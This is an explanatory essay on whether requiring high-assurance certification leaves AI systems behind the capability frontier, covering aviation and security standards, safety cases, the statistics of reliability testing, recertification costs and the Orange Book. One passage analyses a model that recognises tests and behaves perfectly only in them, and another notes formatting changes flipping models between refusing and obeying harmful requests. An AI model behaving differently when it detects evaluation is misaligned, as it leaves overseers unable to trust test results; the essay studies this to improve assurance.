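# Does demanding high assurance freeze AI systems behind the capability frontier?

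## What high assurance is, and the argument that it holds technology back

High assurance means strong, independently checked evidence that a system does what its users require and avoids specified failures. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and some security products must produce such evidence before anyone may rely on what they build, and some researchers and politicians want a similar requirement for developers of advanced AI. A common objection is that verification can take years while AI models improve in months, so people who can get only old approved models may use new unapproved ones instead.

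Certification is the formal decision, by an authority or a body acting for it, that a system meets a stated standard. The case for leaving that decision to an outsider is old. In 1937 an American drug company cleared a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, recounts the episode. Congress afterwards required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

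For software the procedure is more elaborate. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 18 practitioners about Common Criteria, an international security standard for products such as firewalls and smart cards, and DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software. Under both, the developer writes down requirements and gathers evidence that the product meets them, such as design documents and test results. An outside evaluator checks the evidence against the requirements, and under Common Criteria also runs its own tests and looks for vulnerabilities. Another body supervises the evaluators.

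The worse a failure would be, the more evidence a system needs. An assurance level is a grade that sets the amount. DO-178C has five levels, from A for the most critical software down to E for things like passenger entertainment. Common Criteria has seven. The second requires only an informal description of the design, while the seventh requires the developer to supply a formal, mathematical specification.

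None of this guarantees a good product. Common Criteria vendors choose their own laboratory, and Ferreira and colleagues cite the complaint that some choose a lenient one. They also quote an expert who calls belief in DO-178C and related standards superstition. However, several of their interviewees said that evaluation had exposed bugs and improved their products.

### Fixed standards and safety cases

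DO-178C and Common Criteria are fixed standards, in which committees decide in advance what evidence each level requires. The main alternative is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The regulator sets a goal, which in Britain is usually that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", and the developer has to show how the system meets it. Engineers start from the hazards, or possible sources of harm, record what they did to remove or reduce each one, and keep revising the argument until the system is retired.

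Standards and safety cases cause delays at different stages. Evaluators can apply an existing standard fairly predictably, but a new kind of product has to wait for a committee to write one. Developers can start work on a safety case before anyone has agreed on a rule for the technology, but the reviewer then has to judge a new argument every time. A careless developer can also write a safety case without thinking hard about hazards, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

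*Certified Safe* borrows from both. It bases its proposal on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft types. A developer planning a very large training run would first need permission to train. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up requirements for that one model and plan experiments to test each one. The developer could not legally sell the finished model until it passed. Much of the evaluation work would therefore happen during development, and interviews by Ferreira and colleagues suggest that this timing matters a good deal. Aviation evaluators join a project at its start, the project takes three to five years anyway, and the people involved worry little about delay. Common Criteria vendors often arrive with a finished product and sales on hold until it is certified, and they resent evaluations that take a year on average.

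### The argument in seven steps

The objection from speed combines several claims that need different evidence, and three terms help separate them. The capability frontier is what the best systems available at a given date can do, whether or not they are approved. The capability lag is how far the best approved system trails that frontier, measured in months or in task performance. Switching means users leaving approved systems for unverified ones because the approved ones are late, expensive or less capable.

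| Step | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verification takes time and money | Approval records showing long reviews and large bills | Reviews that finish within the normal release cycle |
| 2. AI improves quickly | New models that clearly beat year-old ones at the task in question | A task on which new models have stopped gaining |
| 3. Approved systems fall behind | A gap, on a given date, between the best approved and the best available system | Approved versions that keep level with the frontier |
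| 4. Users notice and care | Complaints or purchases that follow the missing ability | Users content with the older system because it does the job |
| 5. Unverified alternatives are within reach | Unapproved products on open sale or free to download | Laws, prices or physical controls that keep them out of reach |
| 6. Users switch | Counts of people leaving, or of official exemptions | Users who stay despite a known gap and an open alternative |
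| 7. Total risk rises | More harm across all users than without the requirement | Harm among switchers smaller than the harm that approval prevents |

Steps 1 to 3 produce a lag. The remaining steps make that lag dangerous, and any of them could fail even if the lag remains.

Step 2 has had strong support for years. *Certified Safe* compares scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing earns 25%. A leading model from before 2020 scored 32.4%, and by 2024 the best scored 90%, about the level of human specialists. An approved model frozen before 2020 would have been close to useless by 2024.

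The obvious candidates for step 5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the gap between them and closed frontier models as considerably narrower than before. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on a test of practical biological knowledge that could be misused. One test can't show that open-weight models match closed ones in general, but this one covers a subject that regulators worry about. Nobody can recall a downloaded file, so these models would stay in circulation even if a later rule required approval.

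Switching can also happen with official permission. One developer warned Ferreira and colleagues that if certification fails to keep up with technology, "everyone's gonna get waivers and no one's gonna care". The developer knows the system, but a count of waivers would be better evidence than one person's fear.

Step 7 is harder to establish than it sounds. Suppose that with no approval rule everyone would use a system that causes N harms per million uses. Under the rule a share s of users switches to an unverified system that causes U harms, and the others use an approved one that causes A. Total risk rises only if

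s(U − N) > (1 − s)(N − A).

If switchers end up with the system they would have used anyway, the left side is zero, and the rule cannot raise total risk as long as the approved system is safer. So the argument holds only if switching takes people to a worse system than they would otherwise have had, or if the approved system has become the more dangerous one with age. With invented figures of N = 10, A = 2 and U = 20, about 44% of users would have to switch before the rule did net harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues for the first possibility, claiming that closing access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the security problem to "less visible and less governable spaces". Confirming this for an approval rule would require counting harms both in those spaces and among the users who stayed with the approved system.

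### Lag, freeze and the cost of a second approval

If a developer submits every new version for approval and each review takes a year, users of approved systems stay one year behind, and the lag doesn't grow. In a freeze, the approved system stops receiving updates, usually because the developer has decided that another approval is not worth the effort, and the lag keeps growing.

Which of the two happens depends largely on how much time and money it takes to recertify a changed version. People interviewed by Ferreira and colleagues said that evaluators reuse as much evidence as they can after a minor change, but that a major change requires complete recertification. A certificate has little value if evaluation takes longer than the product's life cycle, and some developers now build new versions daily or even hourly.

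Incremental credit is permission to reuse evidence from an approved version when approving a changed one. When an electrician rewires a kitchen, the inspector tests the new circuits and accepts the old certificate for the rest of the house. Partitioning means building a system so that a fault in one part cannot affect another, which lets evaluators approve each part at its own assurance level. Similarly, a fire wall between a house and its garage lets the owner keep petrol in the garage without fireproofing the bedrooms. One evaluator told Ferreira and colleagues that an airliner's entertainment system, for example, may use a video-streaming library that nobody has certified.

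An approved version can also keep its certificate after a flaw is found in it. When Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014, vendors did not have to recertify certified products that contained the flawed version. Ferreira and colleagues call the situation alarming. In a freeze, users may keep relying on products with such flaws long after unapproved competitors have fixed them.

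### Why learned behaviour escapes code-based certification

Ordinary software standards assume that people wrote the software. For example, a programmer might turn the requirement that a warning shall sound below 500 feet into a line of code. An evaluator can trace the requirement to that line and back, and can check that the tests exercise every line, which exposes any code that doesn't correspond to a requirement. Developers instead train a neural network on examples, adjusting a great many numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. An evaluator can't trace requirements to weights in the same way.

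*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes where DO-178C breaks down for neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from data instead of a list of "shall" statements, and nobody can look at a weight and name the requirement it serves. Test coverage also stops being informative, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can score 100%.

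Some accounts attribute the difficulty of assuring AI systems to randomness. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) treats such systems as non-deterministic by design. That overstates the matter for a network with fixed weights, which responds consistently to similar inputs, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. The same work also quotes a better explanation from a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". An evaluator can measure how often the network is right on a sample and estimate how it will do on new inputs, but can't check it for mistakes by reading through it.

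It is also harder to reuse evidence from earlier evaluations. Evaluators of ordinary software skip the parts that haven't changed, but retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so there may be nothing to skip. Under EASA's guidance, even a developer who moves the same trained network to different hardware must work out which evidence still holds.

Regulators have responded by asking for evidence about the learning itself: the quality of the training data, the network's performance on independent data, and bounds on its performance on unseen inputs. EASA will at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a way to certify, at level D, a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision.

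Aviation still has no common standard for machine learning. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The first issue was to cover only level C and below, which leaves out the most critical functions, and only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that ends before the system enters service. The target is now 31 December 2026, according to the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, and a study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is due in mid-2027. EASA published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and the agency had still not answered them by September, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). For learned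 systems in the most critical aircraft functions, then, the authorities have yet to agree on what the test is, which is an earlier obstacle than how long testing takes.

One workaround is a runtime guard, a small verified component that checks an unverified component's outputs during operation and overrides unsafe ones. The guard can be ordinary code, which evaluators know how to trace. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods, including mathematical proof and runtime monitoring, that found none sufficient at every level of criticality.

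### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers who want high assurance for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have no standard to follow, so they have mostly turned to safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the evidence into types that include behavioural tests, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, records from real use and explanations of the model's inner workings.

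It is unclear how much confidence such arguments can justify. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) conceded that there was "little clarity" about what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a fragment of a case that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. To have 95% confidence in the whole fragment, a reader needs about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole is only about 70%.

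Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be very hard to reach for judgements about uncertain future events, and they expect a full case to be harder than a fragment of one. Their calculation assumes the components are independent and all necessary, so several separate arguments for the same claim could improve the result. They leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

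Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier safety cases rely too heavily on tests in which the developer looked for dangerous behaviour at the time of release and did not find it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the evidence. It is also unclear which hazards a frontier safety case has to cover. Aviation has a standard that sets how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk, but frontier developers have to decide that for themselves, as Barrett and colleagues note.

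## Working out the lag: testing time, updates and repeat certification

How far approved systems fall behind depends on how long each approval takes and how often developers seek a new one. Testing takes up part of the approval time. Probability sets a minimum for how long testing takes, and that minimum rises when developers want to rule out rarer failures, because doing so takes more tests.

### How many tests a claim needs

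Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, regardless of what happened before. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants confidence C that the true failure rate is below p needs enough tests that a system failing at rate p would pass them all with probability no higher than 1 − C. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

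For small p, showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most p takes about 3/p tests without a failure. That is about 3,000 tests for a rate of one failure in 1,000 uses, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. At 99% confidence, the number of tests rises to about 4.6/p.

If one test fails, the assessor needs about 4.7/p tests in all to make the same claim with 95% confidence. If the developer fixes the fault, the assessor has a different program to judge. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. They see no way to gain confidence in the fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure. On a strict view, then, the assessor must restart the count of tests after every change.

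For a system that runs continuously, the same formula works with hours in place of uses. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists approximate failure rates for the assurance levels used for aircraft software. At 95% confidence, these rates imply the following test times.

| Aviation level | Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy running | With 10,000 copies running |
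|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| C | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| B | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| A | 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

Aviation authorities do not ask for these hours. Lohn notes that the committee behind DO-178C considered it impossible to quantify software errors the way engineers quantify random hardware faults. Evaluators therefore look at how the developer designed and checked the program. But the target for level A is not excessively strict, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

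### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, goes through the possible ways around the problem. A developer could test many copies at once, but the systems they had in mind were so expensive that the developer could rarely afford more than ten. Even with 10,000 copies, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years if the system met their target of a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight.

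A developer could also extrapolate from how quickly debugging lowers the failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after programmers removed one bug and 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also can't establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli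 imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an assessor who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor updates a prior belief as evidence comes in. An assessor who starts with no knowledge of a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing. An assessor who needs even odds of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must already believe, before testing starts, that the program is roughly that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini found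 no other evidence strong enough to justify such a belief for complex software, including mathematical proof as it stood in 1993.

They also discuss avoiding the problem by designing the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. About 30,000 failure-free tests would support a claim of that failure rate. Whether testing takes weeks or millennia therefore depends partly on how much the designers rely on the software for safety.

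### What changes for AI

Butler and Finelli's one exception to their pessimism was for systems that rarely receive input. If an input arrives only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could support their target. Many uses of AI are similar in that a user asks for one answer or one piece of work at a time. Developers can also copy a model easily and test the copies in parallel. With 1,000 copies each finishing one test per second, the 3 million tests needed to support a claim of one failure in a million uses would take 50 minutes.

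Marking the answers may take much longer. If a person needs one minute to judge each answer, 3 million answers take 50,000 hours. And the formula is valid only if each test is a fresh, fair sample of real use, which is harder to arrange than a large number of tests.

Testers often write one scenario and generate many variants of it. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 30 variants each, and the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together. The assessor then effectively has 100 tests, which support a claimed failure rate of about 3% instead of 0.1%. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by AI agents, calculates margins of error by resampling 76 source tasks, each with all the cases derived from it, so that related cases do not count as separate evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*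 (2022) offers a more general remedy, in which assessors state how much they doubt independence and accept the most pessimistic result consistent with what they know.

Tests can also differ from real use. Lohn observes that developers usually test a model on examples held out from the collection they trained it on, while users bring situations that the collection lacks. Continuous use requires very high accuracy even on familiar inputs. A classifier that processes ten images per second needs an accuracy of about 99.999997% to average one error in 1,000 hours, which is only level D. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong more than once in 100 images, so Lohn thought reliability was a more immediate problem than testing. Language models can be sensitive to details that a tester might not think to vary. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a finding that minor formatting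 changes made leading models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%.

Passing a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at rate p otherwise. The chance of seeing a failure in any one test is then p(1 − r), and n passes support a claim that p is below about 3/(n(1 − r)) instead of 3/n. If the model recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 passes are only as much evidence as 300 passes from a model that recognises none. If it recognises all of them, no number of passes is evidence about p. Assessors can't estimate r from the passes alone, so they need another method, such as comparing test results with records of real use.

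### Proposals to certify AI by statistics

Levy and Perl argue that regulators in the EU, the US and China require developers to control risk without saying in numbers how much is acceptable. They propose that an authority first set a maximum failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A tool called RoMA then takes one input, makes many slightly altered copies, and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each. It fits a normal curve to these scores and uses the curve to estimate how likely a wrong answer's score is to cross a set threshold. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs. Neither tool needs access to the network's weights.

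RoMA is fast. On networks of about 300 neurons, small enough to check exhaustively, it came within 1% of the exact answer in less than 16 minutes. It is weakest on rare failures, because the estimate then depends on the far end of the fitted curve. Levy and Perl concede that the scores do not always follow a normal curve, for example when language models read text with typing errors. They also leave out deliberate attacks.

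gRoMA calculates its margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions but requires a lot of data. It needs about 1.5 million inputs to show with 95% confidence that the true average is no more than one in 1,000 above the estimate, compared with 3,000 failure-free tests under the simple formula. The proposal suits a system with a narrow job, like the automatic braking system in Levy and Perl's case study. For a general-purpose chatbot, the authority would struggle even to define the range of inputs.

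Other researchers want to keep collecting evidence after release. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a machine-learning component's failure probability separately for each kind of situation it meets and updating those estimates as evidence accumulates, since driving enough miles to observe rare accidents is impractical. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a few vehicles and adds more as safe operation justifies it. That could shorten the wait for a first approval, because some of the evidence would come from early users.

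The records have to be detailed enough, though. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the log shows only that the monitor failed, and not which way, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

### How much credit an old version earns

An approved system often has years of good service, which its developer would like to count towards approval of the next version. Under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems, that record counts only if the system and its conditions of use are unchanged. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider the rule too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a reliable system. They accept that it is hard to quantify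 how much of the old evidence still applies after a change.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what the old record is worth to an assessor who assumes nothing beyond what the evidence supports. The key quantity is the assessor's confidence, c, that the new system is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old system is known to fail with probability a on each demand. If the new one is no worse, it might still be exactly as bad. If it is worse, it might fail every time. The highest failure probability that the assessor should expect is therefore

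1 − c(1 − a).

With a = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.101, roughly a hundred times the old system's rate. With complete confidence (c = 1) it is 0.001, the same as the old rate, so even an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse can't claim it is better.

A little testing removes most of this pessimism. In another of the paper's examples, the assessor has 99% confidence that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% confidence that the new one is no worse. The worst-case figure starts at 0.11 and falls to 0.005 after ten failure-free tests and 0.00104 after 1,000. More testing cannot bring it below 0.001, because the assessor has expressed no belief that either system might be better than that.

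To get past this floor, the assessor needs reason to think the old system may be much better than one in 1,000. If there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests of the new system bring the worst case down to about one in 27,000.

Littlewood and colleagues compare these results with the failure-free formula at 99% confidence, for an assessor who knows the old system well enough to give a probability for every possible failure rate. If the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests support a failure rate of one in 38,000. The formula requires 175,000 tests for that rate, so the old record saves over 40% of the testing. If the assessor is 90% confident, 100,000 tests support a rate of only one in 8,800. The formula requires 40,394 tests for that rate, so the old record saves nothing. The comparison is rough, since their figure is a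 worst-case average and the formula gives an upper bound.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that updating the old system's probabilities with the new system's tests gives an optimistic result, even when the assessor is sure that the new system is no worse. In their example with 100,000 tests and complete confidence, the failure rate comes out at about a third of what the cautious method gives.

So credit depends on justifying a high c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which anyone had quantified it. They suggest looking at how often past fixes made similar software worse. Developers have a stronger argument when they only add an independent safety monitor and leave the original system unchanged. Salako and colleagues explain that the new system should then fail dangerously only on demands where the old one would have failed too. This argument doesn't apply to retraining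 a neural network, because retraining may worsen behaviour that nobody meant to change.

A weak claim of improvement may not reduce the required testing at all. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company is 90% confident that its system meets the design target in both an old and a new setting. If the company is also 95% confident that the new setting is no harder than the old one, it could need less new testing, but 80% confidence made no difference.

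### From approval time to lag

Suppose an approval takes C months from submission to certificate, and a developer releases a new version every R months. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

If the developer submits every version on release and evaluators review them in parallel, a review of C months means each version is C months old when it is approved. With a release every R months, it is C + R months old when the next approved version replaces it. For a 12-month review and a release every three months, the newest approved version is 12 to 15 months old.

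If evaluators review one version at a time, the developer submits its newest version whenever a review ends. The approved version then stays in use until the next review ends C months later, so its age runs from C to about 2C months (12 to 24 in this example), or slightly more if it was not brand new when submitted. Neither case is a freeze, because the version in use is still replaced regularly.

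In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini noted that some spacecraft carried relatively old computers with little memory, partly because certification was slow. They suggested that faster machines might have let programmers use more modern methods, so certification may have removed one source of failures while encouraging another.

### How often to seek approval

In practice each approval costs money, and a developer may decide to skip versions. Suppose that an approval costs K, and that the loss from being behind grows at rate g. For example, if g is $0.5 million per month per month, the developer loses $0.5 million a month after one month, $1 million a month after two, and so on. Over an interval of T months between approvals the loss adds up to gT²/2, so the average monthly cost is

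K/T + gT/2.

Longer intervals spread the approval cost K over more months but increase the loss. The total is lowest at T = √(2K/g), the same formula shops use to decide how often to reorder stock. The review time C adds a constant loss of gC per month, so it does not change the best interval. The developer should seek approval every four months if K is $4 million and every 12 months if K is $36 million.

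Incremental credit lowers K because evaluators charge less for evidence they can reuse. The table starts from a full approval at $36 million and is based on the assumption that the cost falls in proportion to the share of evidence reused.

| Evidence reused | Cost of each approval | Best interval | Average monthly cost, without gC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36 million | 12 months | $6 million |
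| Half | $18 million | 8.5 months | $4.2 million |
| Three quarters | $9 million | 6 months | $3 million |
| Eight ninths | $4 million | 4 months | $2 million |

The interval varies with the square root of the cost, so modest credit shortens it only modestly, and a developer has to cut the cost by three quarters to halve it. Partitioning can achieve cuts of that size. If $32 million of the $36 million goes on a separate critical part that rarely changes, an update to everything else costs $4 million. A retrained network may get no credit, but its updates can still be cheap if partitioning confines it to a part that needs less evidence.

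By the same arithmetic, a freeze makes commercial sense when a product has too few months of sales left for another approval to recover its cost. With L months left, one more approval halfway through saves gL²/4 in losses. If the approval costs K = $36 million, the saving is smaller than the cost when L is below about 17 months, so the developer does best to leave the approved version as it is. If K is $4 million, the threshold is under six months.

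The model assumes that losses rise in a straight line, although AI abilities improve in jumps when a new AI system comes out. It also assumes that every review succeeds, that an evaluator is always free to start one, and that customers who leave because of the lag come back once the next version is approved. It leaves out harm to users, including harm from flaws that stay unfixed between approvals.

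The most important omission may be the users' loss, since g measures only the developer's. A developer whose customers have no alternative supplier loses little by waiting, even if those customers would benefit greatly from a newer version. If g were a tenth of its earlier value, a $36 million approval would be worth seeking only every 38 months.

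## Secure operating systems and the US government's Orange Book

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published a standard for secure computers, which became known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. The department offered to evaluate American vendors' products against it free of charge and to list those that passed. Officials hoped agencies would buy from the list and that the prospect of sales would lead vendors to build more secure systems. By 1998 vendors had completed 76 evaluations, but only 15 were in the top three classes.

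The department's problem went back to the 1960s, when computers began to serve several users at once. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner gives the example of the Air Force's transport command. Most of its flights were unclassified, but it occasionally had to plan a classified one, and it wanted to use a mainframe that people without security clearance were also using. By 1970 a panel of experts had concluded that the technology of the time couldn't protect the classified files.

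In 1972 another panel proposed building systems around a security kernel, a small program beneath the rest of the operating system that checks every attempt to access data. If the kernel works and nobody can tamper with it, flaws in the software above it matter much less. This early form of partitioning therefore let evaluators concentrate on the kernel, which had to be small enough for them to analyse completely.

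At first the department paid contractors to build special systems. In *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Schaefer recalls that these systems became fragile as manufacturers stopped making the hardware and developers moved on to other projects. In the late 1970s the department decided instead to evaluate commercial products, which vendors would maintain for all their customers, so one purpose of the scheme was to stop military computers from becoming obsolete. The evaluators worked at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, where Schaefer was chief scientist.

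### The classes from D to A1

The descriptions in this table follow the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The counts come from Lipner and include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the product failed to meet any higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of who did what | 32 |
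| B1 | Secrecy labels on data, with access rules that users can't override | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, and a search for hidden leaks | 6 |
| B3 | A security-critical part small enough to analyse and test | 5 |
| A1 | A formal specification of the design, checked against the model | 4 |

In a system rated C, a file's owner decides who may read it. A system rated B also compares the file's label with the user's clearance. Someone cleared for secret documents can't open a top-secret file, and a program that has read a secret file can't copy it into an unclassified one. These rules are called mandatory controls. A program can also leak information without copying anything, for example by opening and closing a file in a pattern that another program detects by checking whether the file is busy. Developers of systems rated B2 or higher had to look for such covert channels.

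An A1 system had the same features as a B3 system, but its developer had to provide stronger evidence that it was secure. The developer wrote a mathematical model of the security policy, then a formal specification of what each operation at the kernel's interface did. The developer then used an approved proof tool and some informal argument to show that the specified operations obeyed the policy. A1 developers also had to analyse covert channels formally and protect copies from tampering on their way to customers.

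The proof covered only the design, so the program itself might still contain mistakes. The Orange Book's authors had drafted a further class, A2, that required proof of the code, but they dropped it as beyond the state of the art. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, report that on one early project specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day, and that probably fewer than 200 people had the necessary skill. At that speed, one specialist would have needed roughly 7 to 20 years for the 10,000-line kernel of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system rated A1. (Researchers later proved the code of a complete small kernel, seL4.)

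Robert Boyer and J Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called proving a system's design without proving its code a "travesty". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, thought it sensible. He argued that code proofs are useless if the specification is wrong, and that design proofs find serious flaws early. He also observed that by the time evaluators finished with a system, its vendor was three or four versions ahead.

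### How long evaluation took

The first system reached A1 in 1985. The second, in 1991, was Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. Its developers had started work in 1984, and its evaluation took five years. If a developer submitted a successor only after such an evaluation ended, and the successor's evaluation took equally long, the original system would be about ten years old when its replacement was approved.

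Much of the delay came from arguments about what the standard meant. Its authors believed they had written precisely, but Schaefer says they often disagreed with one another when evaluators asked them about particular terms. The centre began issuing formal interpretations, which evaluators treated like case law. Each took weeks, months or years. Meanwhile, a developer might have to choose a design without knowing whether evaluators would accept it. Interpretations also tended to add requirements, so a product could face a stricter test at the end of its evaluation than at the start.

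An early draft of the Orange Book named RACF, an IBM security product, as a candidate for C2, but evaluators rated it C1. Lipner and Schaefer remember the reason differently, though in both accounts IBM preferred a faster product to a higher rating. Lipner remembers a dispute about clearing old data from storage before reuse, which IBM thought would slow the system too much. Schaefer remembers that IBM let customers turn off the record of user activity to improve performance.

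The Orange Book required little design documentation for C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were also insisting on more than vendors expected because they couldn't otherwise understand the products. Evaluation was free, but Lipner says that vendors added staff or hired contractors to write documents that their own programmers did not use.

A rating applied to one release on particular hardware, and a typical rated product was several maintenance releases behind the version on sale. The centre created a rating-maintenance programme, RAMP, to avoid repeating whole evaluations. The vendor trained its own security analysts, who sorted the changes in each release by their effect on security, extended the tests and ran them again. They presented the results to a board of experts, who could recommend carrying the rating over to the new release.

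RAMP gave vendors substantial incremental credit, because their own staff could do most of the work, but it covered only classes up to B1. The centre's staff did not agree on how to do the same for B2 and above while Schaefer was there, so the vendors with the most expensive evidence had the least help in reusing it.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, began planning an A1 system for its VAX computers in 1981. Its engineers first considered a kernel with new software on top that would imitate VMS, the main VAX operating system. Building this would have cost about as much as developing VMS itself, and the engineers would have had to update the imitation whenever VMS changed.

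They decided to imitate the hardware instead, as Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. Their kernel was a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran VMS or ULTRIX, Digital's version of Unix, with few modifications. The kernel put a secrecy label on each virtual machine and each virtual disk as a whole, and left individual files to the operating system inside. An attacker who took control of one virtual machine could affect only those that shared disks with it.

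VMS changed often but the hardware interface seldom did, so this design would also have let Digital release new versions of VMS without altering the part that evaluators had to examine.

The VAX processor made the job harder because it had four levels of privilege and VMS used all four, but the kernel needed the highest for itself. The engineers combined the top two levels of each virtual machine into the second level of the real processor, and altered the processor's built-in instructions to hide this from VMS. VMS lost no effective security, because programs at its second level could already promote themselves to the first. To save time when a virtual machine used a disk or printer, the engineers replaced a long series of interruptions to the kernel with a single request.

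The kernel was fast enough for Digital's own programmers to use. On a typical day about 40 engineers and managers were logged in to virtual machines on one VAX 8800, where they wrote and compiled the kernel itself. Karger and colleagues called the response time adequate and believed that no earlier security kernel had supported its own development team.

A prototype was running by 1984, and outside customers began full field tests in late 1989. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the tests were highly successful and that the developers were confident the kernel could earn an A1 rating. However, the developers never finished the formal specification. The kernel had grown to almost 50,000 executable statements, and the specification alone would have exceeded 12,000 lines. Digital cancelled the project in 1990, while the evaluation was still under way.

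### Why Digital cancelled it

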